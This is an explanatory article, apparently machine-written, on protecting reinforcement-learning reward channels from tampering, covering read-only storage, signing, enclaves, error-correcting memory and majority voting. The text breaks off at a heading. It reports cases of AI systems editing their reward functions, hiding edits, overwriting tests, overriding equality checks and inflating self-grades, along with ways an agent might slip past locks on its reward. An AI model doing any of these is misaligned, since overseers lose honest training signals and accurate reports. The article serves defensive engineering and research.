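# Tamper-resistant reward channels: read-only storage, fault-tolerant hardware and cross-checked signals

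## What is a reward channel, and where can it be tampered with?

Designing tamper-resistant reward channels is a branch of safety engineering for AI systems that learn from a score or act on one. An *agent* is a program that takes actions, such as driving a robot, playing a game or editing a codebase. In reinforcement learning, one of the main ways to build agents, the agent receives a number called the *reward* after it acts, and training adjusts the program so that actions followed by high rewards become more frequent. A program or model called the *reward function* computes the reward from observations. The *reward channel* is the whole path from the state of the world to the agent, including the sensors, the reward function, the storage that holds its output and whatever delivers that output to the agent.

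Training pushes the agent towards whatever raises its reward. If something alters the channel so that the reward no longer reflects how well the agent does the task, training still runs normally but teaches the wrong behaviour. Engineers therefore try to store the reward function where the agent cannot write to it, run it on hardware that corrects errors or overrides them by majority vote, and accept a signal only when several sources agree. Each of these measures protects only some parts of the channel.

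### The boundary in the textbook

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, describes a loop between an agent and its environment. At each time step, the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and selects an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is always a single number, and enters a new state. Informally, the agent's goal is to maximize its total reward over the long run.

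*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the book's third chapter, treats anything that the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. In a robot, this boundary usually falls well inside the casing, so the motors, linkages and sensing hardware belong to the environment. The computation of the reward does too, even when its circuits sit in the same body, because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's "ability to change arbitrarily". An earlier draft of the chapter says more bluntly that the agent should not be able to "simply decree that the reward has been received" in the way that it can simply pick a different action.

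This rule determines which box in a diagram the reward belongs in, but it has no effect on the robot. If the agent and the reward program run side by side in the same computer memory, nothing separates them unless somebody builds a barrier. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that even the most abstract rewards, such as the score of a board game, "must be computed somewhere", in a sensor or a set of transistors, where an agent with broad enough reach could in principle tamper with them. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the more general point that traditional models let the agent act on the world from outside, whereas a real agent is one more physical system made of modifiable parts. The glossary of *REALab* (2020), a simulated setting for studying tampering, calls feedback "embedded" when the mechanisms that provide it can be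 influenced.

Separating the agent from its reward machinery helps somewhat. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) notes that tampering becomes possible when the agent acts in the same environment that computes its rewards. A robot that learns in a simulator may still be able to tamper with a reward program running outside the simulated room, because the simulator is also software. In the game Super Mario World, for example, certain sequences of ordinary moves make the machine execute arbitrary code, so an agent could in theory program itself a higher score from inside the game. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) cites this case, calls such examples somewhat contrived, and leaves open whether careful software design would prevent the problem in practice.

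### A cleaning robot, link by link

One example is a floor-cleaning robot that photographs the floor. A classifier (a model that sorts images into categories) labels the photograph clean or dirty, and the robot earns a reward of 1 for clean and 0 for dirty. It is similar to a robot in Amodei and colleagues, which earns reward for not seeing any messes and might close its eyes.

The channel begins at the floor, where sweeping dirt under a rug makes the surface look clean in a photograph. The camera turns light into pixels, and taping a printed picture of a spotless floor over the lens makes it record only that picture. The classifier then uses a large set of stored numbers, its parameters, to turn the pixels into a label. Anyone who can rewrite those parameters can make it label every photograph as clean.

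The verdict now sits in memory as a 1 or a 0 until the learning program reads it. Before then, a single write to the right memory cell turns failure into success. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) illustrates the same weak point in agents that rewrite their own supporting code. An auditing model flagged tampering in released runs of all five systems examined. In the paper's illustration, two edited lines replace a measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 just before the program saves it to disk.

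The last step is the learning update, which reads the stored number and adjusts the robot's behaviour. Even if the stored reward is correct, a corrupted update program can credit it to the wrong action, so the robot learns to do something that nobody rewarded.

An agent could also tamper with a classifier through the labelled photographs that people supply to train it. Leike and colleagues list this feedback among the parts that an agent might interfere with, along with the observation, the code and the machine register that holds the reward.

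### Function tampering, input tampering and reward gaming

Everitt and colleagues write the reward in a notation that sorts these cases:

R(S; Θ)

For the robot, S is the observed state, which is the photograph as it reaches the classifier. Θ (theta) stands for the parameters of the reward function R. Everitt and colleagues first treat S as the true state of the world and consider imperfect observation later, but the robot's reward function receives only a picture of the floor. They also distinguish two versions of Θ, one for the *implemented* reward function, which actually runs, and one for the *intended* reward function, which the designers meant.

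To illustrate the differences, suppose the classifier gives each photograph a cleanliness score between 0 and 1, and the robot earns its reward when the score passes 0.9. That threshold is part of Θ. The floor is filthy, so an accurate photograph of it scores 0.3 and the reward is 0.

Lowering the threshold to 0.2 makes the reward 1, and so does overwriting the 0 in memory. Both are *function tampering*, which covers changes to the reward function, its parameters or its stored output. (Some authors call this wireheading, an older and looser word.) Taping the printed picture over the lens without changing any of these is *input tampering*. The photograph scores 0.97 and the reward program runs exactly as written, but S is false. If the robot instead drives to the one corner that was already clean and stays there, its photograph is genuine and also scores 0.97. This is *reward gaming*, and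 here R itself is wrong, because the designers rewarded a clean picture when they wanted a clean room. In all of these cases, the learning update receives the same reward of 1.

Distinguishing gaming from tampering is useful in practice because they need different remedies. Leike and colleagues observe that a better reward model could in principle fix gaming, while tampering bypasses or changes the reward model and so may call for stronger software and hardware around it. Protecting the classifier would not get the robot out of its corner, because the robot is gaming the reward without tampering with it.

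The literature uses these terms less consistently. "Reward hacking" is often the umbrella term, as in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025), which lists the same three divisions under it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead distinguishes flawed reward signals from learning environments with too few constraints, and acknowledges that the border is fuzzy because rewards and environments specify a task jointly. Hiding the dirt under the rug is similarly hard to classify. It counts as input tampering under Everitt and colleagues' loose definition, which is inappropriate influence on the information that the reward function has about the world. But someone who thinks the designers should have weighed the dirt in the robot's bin could reasonably call it gaming.

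Not every change to Θ is tampering. The designers may relabel some photographs and retrain the classifier as maintenance. Everitt and colleagues assume that the users have in mind certain conditions under which the implemented function will come to match the intended one. The agent tampers with the function when it influences it by making some of those conditions fail. A description of states, actions and rewards is therefore not enough to identify tampering, because someone must first decide which part of the world counts as the reward function and which changes to it are legitimate.

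### Who or what makes the change

Everitt and colleagues use "reward tampering" only for the agent's own influence on the reward process. An engineer also has to worry about outsiders and accidents, since they can corrupt the same links.

| Source of the change | Change to Θ or the stored output | Change to S |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The robot overwrites the stored 0 with a 1 | The robot covers its own lens with the picture |
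| An outsider | An intruder installs a doctored classifier | A visitor hangs the picture in front of the camera |
| An accidental fault | A bit flips in memory | Grease clouds the lens |

An accident can lower the reward as easily as raise it. An outsider tampers on purpose, but not necessarily to raise the reward. A saboteur, for example, might want a robot to learn to avoid the kitchen. The agent's advantage is that it makes many attempts, because training is a long search for whatever raises the reward.

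These sources can also overlap. Suppose the grease accidentally makes dim corners look clean in photographs. Training will strengthen any behaviour that leads to the false reward, so after enough rounds the robot will linger in dim corners. Amodei and colleagues note that, for the agent, such a bug is part of how the environment works, so exploiting it is as valid as any other strategy. They add that an agent that has found an easy source of reward will not be inclined to stop. A defence designed for random faults may therefore have to deal with faults that the agent systematically exploits.

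### Integrity, secrecy and the trusted base

Calling part of the channel "secure" can mean that it has *integrity*, so nobody can alter it without permission, or *secrecy*, so nobody can read it without permission. Sutton and Barto's boundary requires only integrity, because it marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, "not of its knowledge". The agent may know exactly how its reward arises and still find the task hard, just as a person can understand how a Rubik's Cube turns but be unable to solve it.

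Amodei and colleagues list proposals for protecting the integrity of the reward signal and for keeping its workings secret from the agent. A sandbox protects integrity by isolating the agent from the signal. A training technique they call adversarial blinding is meant to preserve secrecy, and would keep the agent from learning how its reward is produced.

Secrecy and write protection each leave a gap on their own. If the robot can read the classifier but not change it, it can search for a pattern of streaks that makes a dirty floor score as clean. Leike and colleagues point out that the agent cannot feed the reward model arbitrary pixels, so it has to create the deceptive scene in its actual surroundings. If the classifier is secret but the memory is unprotected, a robot can stumble on the right memory write without understanding the classifier. Wang and colleagues classify the two failures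 separately. One of their conditions requires a protected object's contents to stay unchanged, and another requires the agent to use only the access it is permitted. An agent that reads the hidden answers to its own test violates only the second condition, but its score is still worthless.

Every protection also depends on things it does not protect. Security engineers call these the *trusted base*, meaning the parts of a system that must work correctly for a protection to hold. For the claim that the robot cannot alter its classifier's parameters, the trusted base includes the operating system that blocks the write, the memory chip, the tool that installs legitimate updates and the people who hold that tool's password. It does not include the camera, because covering the lens does not change the parameters. For the more ambitious claim that the robot earns reward only when the floor is clean,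 the trusted base also includes the camera, the lighting, the accuracy of the classifier and the absence of rugs that could hide dirt. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a reward channel is secure without specifying the claim.

A small trusted base is easier to defend than a large one. Amodei and colleagues note that the chance of a bug rises steeply with the complexity of the code. They recommend testing parts of the system or proving mathematically that they meet their specifications (formal verification). They also suggest that a small, highly reliable core might keep the rest of the system behaving properly. They do not expect careful engineering to catch every bug.

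### After training ends

The reward channel can still matter after training, when an agent no longer needs learning updates, because many agents keep a *decision-weighting component*. This is the part of a running agent that scores its options, such as a utility function or an estimate of how well each action will turn out. *GUI-Shepherd* (2025), which concerns agents that operate graphical interfaces, uses one model both to supply rewards during training and to score several candidate actions at each step afterwards. The agent then executes the action with the highest score.

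*RoVer* (2025) does much the same for robots, using an external reward model to choose among the proposals of a control model whose parameters stay frozen. In *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), the scorer gives several yes-or-no verdicts on each candidate action, and their average determines the choice. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) uses an off-the-shelf language model to choose, rather than a purpose-built value estimate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) compares this use of reward models to the search in Go programs, where value estimates guide the choice of move during play.

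Suppose the cleaning robot ships with such a component, which scores "scrub", "move on" and "return to dock" against the current photograph. The score depends on an observed state and on stored parameters, as R(S; Θ) does, so it can be corrupted in the same ways. In training, a false reward acts through the learning update, so a single one among many thousands usually does little, while a persistent one teaches a habit that remains after the channel is repaired. In a deployed robot, one false score can decide the next action. Once somebody restores the component, later choices are sound again, but the robot may already have stayed in its dock for a week and left the floor dirty.

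## What does a read-only reward function protect against?

The most direct way to protect a reward function is to store it where the agent may be able to read it but cannot change it. Eurisko, an AI program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s, lacked this protection. It searched for discoveries in fields such as mathematics, games and chip design using rules of thumb called heuristics, each with a score for its worth. Eurisko could invent new heuristics and rewrite old ones, including those that judged its own results.

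One new heuristic, H59, quickly rose almost to the top of the scale. Lenat recounts in *EURISKO* (1983) that he watched it closely to find out why. Whenever Eurisko made a promising conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. It did nothing else useful, according to Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984).

Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

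*Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) quotes Lenat's account of another incident. Lenat would leave Eurisko running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its rules of judgement so that making no errors counted as much as making productive discoveries. Eurisko then did nothing for the rest of the night, because a program that does nothing makes no errors.

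The overnight failure was function tampering, because Eurisko changed the standard by which it judged its work. H59 was closer to input tampering, because it falsified the credit records that the standard relied on without changing the standard itself. Protecting the code that computes the ratings would have prevented the overnight failure, but it would have stopped H59 only if that code also controlled what could write to the credit records.

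Eurisko also did well by exploiting rules it could not change. In 1981, Lenat entered it in a national tournament of Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. It won the tournament. This was reward gaming, and making the rules read-only would not have prevented it.

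### Language models that can change their own scores

Four decades later, the AI company Anthropic gave a language model a similar opportunity. *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes how researchers trained the model on a series of tasks that each offered a way to cheat. The earliest stage rewarded it for echoing a user's political views. Later stages involved more serious cheating, such as altering a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. Finally, the researchers gave the model access to a version of its own code, in which it could edit the reward function. They never trained it in that last setting.

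The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and hid the tampering in seven of them. A comparison model, trained only to be helpful, made no attempts in 100,000 trials; at the same rate, it would have made about 137. Adding standard training for harmlessness did not significantly change the rate. Training away the flattery reduced it substantially, but not to zero.

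Anthropic stresses that the setting was artificial. The researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training and gave it a hidden scratchpad for its plans. They made no claim about how often models in ordinary use would do the same.

Later researchers found related behaviour without a curriculum designed to teach it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites a report by METR, which evaluates AI models, on cheating by models such as OpenAI's o3. In some cases, a model replaced the clock function that a scoring program used. Wang and colleagues' audit of self-improving agents is more recent evidence. Write protection would have made the 45 edits in Anthropic's experiment fail, but the model would still have tended to attempt them.

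In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) studied a simpler arrangement, in which a model grades its own work. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles in one sentence. In the "Control" condition, an external measure of accuracy set the reward. In "Honest", the model also graded itself, but its grade did not affect the reward. In "Selfgrade", the model's grade was the reward. Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so a difference between them must come from the grade's control over the reward.

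A short calculation shows why Selfgrade favours inflated grades. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that a top grade always earns 1 and that honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1. Let γ (gamma), a number from 0 up to but not including 1, be the factor by which each further step into the future reduces a reward's value. Always giving the top grade is worth:

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

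Working honestly for one step and then inflating every later grade is worth at most:

r + γ / (1 − γ)

The difference is at least 1 − r, whatever the value of γ. If honest work earns at most 0.8, for example, the model loses at least 0.2 with each honest step.

The models behaved much as this predicts. When Llama's own grades set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. In Selfgrade, the gap between grade and accuracy reached about 0.92 on summaries but only about 0.20 on film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right.

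In the Honest condition, the models still overrated their summaries by about 0.55. Separating the grade from the reward removed the incentive to inflate the grade, but it did not make the models good judges of their own work. Africa and Ting caution that larger models might behave differently.

Neither model altered the reward function in this study. It ran as written, setting the reward to whatever grade the model gave. Storing the function on a read-only chip would have changed nothing, because the model supplied the grade that the function used.

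### Writable, read-only and hidden tests

Zhong and colleagues compared different kinds of access to a grader. They took programming tasks from existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might require the answer 3 when the instructions imply 2. They told the models to follow the instructions, so a model could pass the tests only by cheating.

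On 349 tasks based on real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. The models could edit the test files, although they were instructed not to. On a set of simpler tasks, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time.

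The researchers then restricted access to the tests. Hiding them reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped the models from cheating by editing them. This helped most with models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, because the Claude models cheated mainly by changing the tests, which accounted for over 79% of their cheating on the tasks with contradictory tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

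Some of those methods work even when nobody can edit the tests. A program can recognize a particular test and return the expected answer, or count how often the test calls it and change its answer on the second call. It can also return an object with its own definition of equality, which makes it match whatever the test expects. The test file is intact, but the comparison runs partly on code that the agent wrote, so a correct verdict depends on untrusted code.

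This was an evaluation of finished models, so they received no reward for passing a test. In training, the reward for each successful cheat would make the next one more likely.

### Ways to lock a reward function

Designers can lock a reward function at several levels of a computer. The stronger methods generally keep working even when an intruder controls more of the machine. Suppose the cleaning robot's learning program and its dirt classifier share one computer.

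File permissions are the simplest method. The operating system records which user accounts may write to each file. If the classifier belongs to one account and the agent runs under another, the system blocks the agent's edits. This relies on the operating system and on anyone with administrator rights, who can override the permissions. It also relies on careful setup, because on many systems an agent that can write to a folder can replace a protected file inside it. If the agent and the classifier share an account, permissions offer little protection, because a file's owner can usually restore its own write access.

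With a read-only mount, the operating system attaches a whole disk or set of folders and rejects every write through that attachment, from any account, so there are fewer individual settings to get wrong. But an administrator can usually reattach the disk with writing allowed, and any program that can write to the disk by another route can still change its contents.

These methods protect the stored copy of the classifier, but the computer has to load the classifier into working memory to run it. *Memory protection* covers the loaded copy. The operating system assigns each running program its own region of memory, and the processor blocks programs from writing to each other's regions. This protection relies on the operating system, the processor and the memory chips, where software can sometimes flip bits it has no permission to write.

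Memory protection separates one program from another, but not the parts of a single program. If a grader loads an agent's code into its own program to test it, that code may be able to replace the grader's functions, such as the clock function used for scoring. Making the files on disk read-only would not prevent this.

Read-only chips and fuses do not depend on the operating system. A manufacturer can permanently set the contents of a read-only memory chip during production. A fuse stores one bit, which an electric current can change irreversibly. Even software with full control of the computer cannot rewrite the chip or restore a blown fuse. The designers still have to trust the manufacturer, prevent anyone from swapping the chip, and make sure the processor uses the locked classifier, not an altered copy elsewhere. Fuses have too little capacity for a classifier's millions of parameters,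 so they are better suited to storing a key or a version number.

Code signing can protect something much larger, such as a classifier. The designers use a private key to create a digital signature for it. When the robot starts, a small program in read-only memory checks the signature with the matching public key and does not load the classifier if even one bit has changed. This ensures that only approved code starts, provided that the checking program works, the cryptography is sound and nobody has stolen the private key. The check cannot detect changes made after start-up, so the robot still needs memory protection.

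A *secure enclave* is a region of memory that the processor shields even from the operating system and administrators. *Remote attestation* lets another computer check what is running inside. The processor computes a fingerprint of the loaded code and signs it with a key built into the chip. A separate training computer could then accept rewards only from an enclave running the approved classifier. This scheme requires trusting the chip's manufacturer and design, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in enclave hardware. The operating system also delivers the photograph to the enclave and can refuse to run the enclave.

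The reward itself can't be read-only, because it changes with every photograph. At most, designers can allow only the reward program to write it and only the learning program to read it. Enforcing that rule also requires a trustworthy operating system or processor.

### The update problem

Making a reward function read-only also preserves its errors. Suppose the robot's owner replaces a grey carpet with dark floorboards, and the classifier starts labelling clean boards as dirty. If nobody can change the classifier, the robot will keep learning from false rewards until someone replaces the hardware.

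Designers often need to fix reward functions because they may discover a loophole only when an agent uses it. After Eurisko won, the Traveller organisers banned repairs to damaged ships, which made one of its most effective designs nearly useless. They could do this because they, unlike Eurisko, could edit the rulebook.

Signed updates give a robot's designers the same ability. The robot accepts a new classifier if its signature is valid, so the designers have to protect the private key. This is easier than protecting the whole classifier, because a key is small and can stay on a device that the agent never touches. But anyone who obtains the key can install any reward function, and it will pass every check.

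Signing classifiers with a secret key also doesn't stop the robot from accepting an old version with a known flaw, because the old signature is still valid. The robot needs a way to reject earlier versions, such as a version counter that can only go up. A signature also shows who approved a classifier, not whether it works. If the designers retrain the classifier on photographs the robot took, the robot's behaviour will influence the next version, and the designers could unknowingly sign a corrupted classifier.

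The designers can require several people to approve each update and test it on photographs from another source. They can also delay installation to give others time to object. These precautions make a malicious update harder to install, but they also slow legitimate repairs. The robot keeps learning from the faulty classifier during the delay unless someone pauses training.

### Would a lock hold against a more capable agent?

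Yampolskiy expects a hidden or hard-wired reward function to work for early AI systems and those less capable than people, but he thinks it would probably backfire with a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any person. He gives three reasons, drawing on earlier work by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. An agent without access to its reward function may be less capable than one that has it. A superintelligent agent would probably break through the security or get access through a third party. It might also use any means available to influence its designers if it realized they had restricted it.

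The loss of capability depends on the type of restriction. Yampolskiy groups hidden, encrypted and hard-wired reward functions together, but in coding experiments by Zhong and colleagues, hiding the tests hurt legitimate performance and making them read-only restored it. At least on those tasks, the loss came from secrecy rather than write protection.

The experiments provide little evidence about whether current agents would bypass read-only protection. Anthropic left the reward code open to editing, and Zhong and colleagues implemented their read-only setting by undoing any edits before scoring. Still, an agent that can write and run code can look for a badly set permission or a software flaw, as a human intruder would. It could succeed without being superintelligent if it were skilled enough to get past the particular protection used. This is one reason to run a grader in a separate environment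 from the agent.

Yampolskiy's concern about influence on the designers also has a mild present-day counterpart. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that contradicted its instructions and justified it as "backward compatibility". Another model checking for cheating accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether Claude had misunderstood the task or invented an excuse. Either way, a similarly plausible explanation might persuade a hurried engineer to sign a bad update.

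Yampolskiy also considers letting an agent edit its reward function temporarily, with the original returning after a set time or number of steps. He objects that the agent could make one temporary edit after another and end up in the same undesirable state. (His argument that even an agent with 99% accuracy in judging its own modifications would soon go astray is a separate one.)

His objection is convincing when the reset runs on a timer. If the robot's classifier resets every hour, the robot can lower the threshold after each reset and collect false rewards until the next one. But Zhong and colleagues restored the original tests before scoring, so edits to them did not affect the score. A reset before every use can therefore work much like a lock, as long as the agent cannot alter the clean copy or the program that restores it.

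Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, makes the stronger claim that no system can be isolated from a superintelligence. He argues that a superintelligence can, by definition, get around a protection in ways its human designers could not think of, including by manipulating people.

He uses a sliding-tile puzzle to show what would happen next. A program scores 100 points for solving the puzzle, minus one for each move. The shortest solution takes two moves and scores 98. If the program can replace the scoring rule with one that always gives infinity, no solution can score higher, so it stops working on the puzzle. Menezes concludes that a designed superintelligence would eventually become inert. Before then, it would pass through a dangerous period in which it was more capable than people but could not yet defeat their best protection, and better protection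 would make that period longer.

A system can be much better than people at defeating security measures and still be unable to defeat all of them, so the definition of superintelligence does not prove that isolation is impossible. Software cannot restore a blown fuse, however intelligent its author, and no plausible computer could try every possible value of a long cryptographic key. A superintelligence might instead find a flaw in the chip, deceive someone who holds the key or falsify the reward function's inputs. Menezes's claim is therefore more plausible for a whole reward channel, including the people who maintain it, than for any single component. His puzzle example also assumes that the program evaluates the edit by the new scoring rule, but whether it does depends on how its designers built it.

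Menezes also classifies existing symbolic programs, neural networks and reinforcement learners as not capable enough to manipulate their own utility functions. But Eurisko, a symbolic program, had changed its own standards of judgement more than 30 years earlier, and Anthropic's language model later edited its reward function. Neither system was superintelligent, but both had write access, so restricting that access makes sense for present systems even if no restriction would work forever.

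### Fixed goals and changing concepts

Read-only storage can keep a goal unchanged while the agent's understanding of it changes. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes *motivation drift*, a change in an agent's preferences, from *representation drift*, a change in its concepts. A person who learns to like mushrooms has undergone the first, and one who decides that cows count as pets, and so starts protecting them, has undergone the second. Hard-wiring an agent's goals prevents motivation drift but not representation drift.

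One example is a machine built to make as many diamonds as possible. Its designers might define a diamond by the arrangement of its carbon atoms, but the machine may misapply that definition once it learns about quarks and deeper layers of physics. A goal such as human happiness is much harder to specify because nobody has a physical definition of it.

Herd and colleagues suggest that people cope better with changing concepts because they come to value intermediate goals directly. A Christian who loses their faith may still think that helping the poor is worthwhile. But this flexibility also lets preferences drift, and may lead an agent to deliberately alter its own goals or perceptions. Hard-wired goals prevent motivation drift and reduce the risk of deliberate changes, but the agent could misinterpret them, with catastrophic results. To keep both the goal and its interpretation from drifting,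 designers would have to specify the goal completely by hand, without relying on the agent's intelligence to interpret it. For a goal like happiness, Herd and colleagues think this is either impossible or impractically slow.

Their argument rests on thought experiments rather than measurements, and it applies to some reward functions more than others. The cleaning robot's classifier has its own fixed parameters, so it will label the same photograph the same way whatever the robot learns. Representation drift becomes a problem when the locked part depends on something still learning. For example, a written grading guide can stay the same while further training changes how a language model interprets it.

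The robot would have this problem if its designers dropped the separate classifier to save computing power. Suppose they instead find a signal inside the robot's own neural network that responds to dirt, and lock in a rule that rewards the robot when that signal is low. Further training might change the network so that the signal responds to shadows. The rule would be unchanged, but the robot would now earn its reward by staying in well-lit rooms.

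## How do error-correcting memory and redundant computers protect a decision?

A write-protected value can still change. Ordinary working memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away unless the memory chip keeps renewing it. Heat, an ageing cell or a particle of radiation can disturb the charge and turn a 1 into a 0 without any program writing to it. File permissions and signed start-up code cannot prevent this, because they only control who may write and what may start.

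Processors can also fail by giving wrong results without reporting an error. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which concerns calculations on encrypted data, calls these hardware failures *silent data corruption*. Their causes include temporary faults, subtle manufacturing defects and design bugs that testing missed.

*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) collects figures from large computing fleets. Meta found silent corruption on about one machine in 1,000, and large AI training runs can have an incident every one to two weeks. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs), the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and faults in the GPUs' memory caused 17% of the stoppages. Unlike silent corruption, these failures were noticeable because they stopped the run. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*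 (2026) notes that Google and Alibaba have also reported silent corruption, and that Amazon has studied its effects on language models trained with faulty or aged hardware.

These figures cover all kinds of data, not just rewards. A single corrupted value matters most in a deployed agent, which may act on it immediately.

### Repairing a flipped bit

Suppose the cleaning robot's decision-weighting component scores each option from 0 to 15. It gives "scrub" 11 and "return to dock" 6, so the robot should scrub. In binary, 11 is 1011.

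An *error-correcting code* stores extra bits that make it possible to detect or repair a limited number of flips. Richard Hamming, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, introduced a well-known family of them in 1950. His (7,4) code stores four data bits in seven positions. The data go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, counting from the left, and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits. Each check bit belongs to a group:

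- Group 1 contains positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Group 2 contains positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Group 4 contains positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The memory controller, the circuit that reads and writes the memory, sets each check bit so that its group has an even number of 1s. For 1011, the data bits in group 1 are 1, 0 and 1, which include two 1s, so the check bit is 0. The data bits in group 2 include three 1s, so its check bit is 1. Those in group 4 include two, so its check bit is 0. The stored word is 0110011.

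If position 6 then flips, the word becomes 0110001. When the controller next reads it, it counts the 1s in each group again. Group 1 is still even, but groups 2 and 4 are odd. Adding the labels of the odd groups gives 2 + 4 = 6, the position of the flipped bit. This sum, called the *syndrome*, locates the error because each position belongs to exactly those groups whose labels add up to its number. The controller flips position 6 back and returns 11.

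This code can't correct two flips, because their combined syndrome points to a third bit that has not flipped. The usual remedy is to add an eighth bit that makes the total number of 1s even. The word 0110011 has four 1s, so its eighth bit is 0. An odd total means that an odd number of bits have flipped, and the controller assumes it was one. An even total with a nonzero syndrome means at least two flips, which the controller can report but not repair. Engineers call this SECDED, for "single error correction, double error detection".

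| Positions that flipped | First seven bits | Syndrome | Total of 1s | What the controller does | Score for "scrub" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0110011 | 0 | Even | Accepts the word | 11 |
| 6 | 0110001 | 6 | Odd | Flips position 6 back | 11 |
| 6 and 7 | 0110000 | 1 | Even | Reports an error | None |
| 3, 6 and 7 | 0100000 | 2 | Odd | Flips position 2 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 6 and 7 | 0000000 | 0 | Even | Accepts the word | 0 |

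With three flips, the controller finds what looks like a single error in position 2, "corrects" it and returns a wrong score of 0, so the robot goes back to its dock. Any three flips in this small code produce a wrong value in the same way. Four flips go undetected only if they turn one valid word into another, which 14 of the 70 possible sets of four do. Memory chips use longer words, where some triple flips are still flagged as uncorrectable.

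Random faults rarely flip several bits in one word at once, but single flips can accumulate in a word that goes unread for a long time. In a theoretical study of computing with unreliable parts, Gács (1986) points out that stored information decays and needs active maintenance. Many machines therefore "scrub" their memory, reading and rewriting every word at intervals to repair a single flip before a second occurs in the same word.

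### Voting among computers

Error-correcting memory protects a score only after something has computed it. If a faulty processor works out 0 for "scrub" instead of 11, the memory stores the 0 with correct check bits. To catch such errors, engineers run the same calculation on more than one computer. Comparing the answers from two computers can reveal a disagreement but not which computer is wrong. With three, a *voter* can take the answer that at least two give. This is triple modular redundancy, the simplest form of majority voting.

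Let R be the probability that one computer gives the right answer, and suppose the three fail independently. All three are right with probability R³, and exactly two are right with probability 3R²(1 − R). Adding these gives the probability that the majority is right:

3R² − 2R³

If R is 0.9, the result is 0.972, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. If R is 0.4, the result is 0.352, which is worse than using one computer. The break-even point is 0.5, because voting strengthens whichever answer each computer is more likely to give.

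The voter can fail as well. If it works with probability V, the whole system works with probability V(3R² − 2R³). With R = 0.9 and V = 0.9, that is about 0.875, so the robot would be better off with one computer and no voter. V has to exceed about 0.926 before voting helps. *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) assesses the effects of imperfect voters and checks its calculations by simulating random component failures in a hypothetical computer. A voter is usually much simpler than the computers it compares, and so more reliable. Designers can also triplicate the voters, as they did in the guidance computer of the Saturn rockets.

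But the robot has only one set of wheels, so something has to send it a single command. The mathematician John von Neumann observed in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), that a machine with a single output line cannot be more reliable than the last component on that line.

He also worked out what happens when every part is unreliable, including the voters. Let η (eta) be the probability that each of a voter's three inputs is wrong, and ε (epsilon) the probability that the voter itself malfunctions. If the input errors are independent, the voter's output is wrong with probability:

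ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The second bracket is the majority formula again, applied to errors instead of right answers. Von Neumann studied repeated voting, in which the output of one round feeds the next. If ε is 8%, the error rate settles at about 10%, provided it starts below half. If ε is one in six or more, the error rate drifts towards 50%, which is no better than chance. His proof for circuits of any design required ε to stay within a much stricter limit of 0.73%.

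That construction was also impractical, because each step in the calculation roughly tripled the number of parts, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶. His alternative, *multiplexing*, sends every signal along a bundle of wires and counts it as a "yes" if at least 93% are active and a "no" if at most 7% are. For a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each failing 0.5% of the time, he calculated that limiting errors to one every eight hours would require bundles of 14,000 wires. Adding 25% more wires to each bundle would make the machine about 1,600 times more reliable. Modern components fail so rarely that three copies are often enough.

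Von Neumann assumed that a part's chance of failing does not depend on the time or its inputs, and called this "an unrealistic assumption". Independence between the copies matters even more for a reward channel. If a flaw in the classifier makes it mislabel 5% of photographs, then three computers running it, or 1,000, will all mislabel the same 5%. The majority formula does not apply to this kind of failure, which is called a *common-cause failure*.

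### Computers that give conflicting reports

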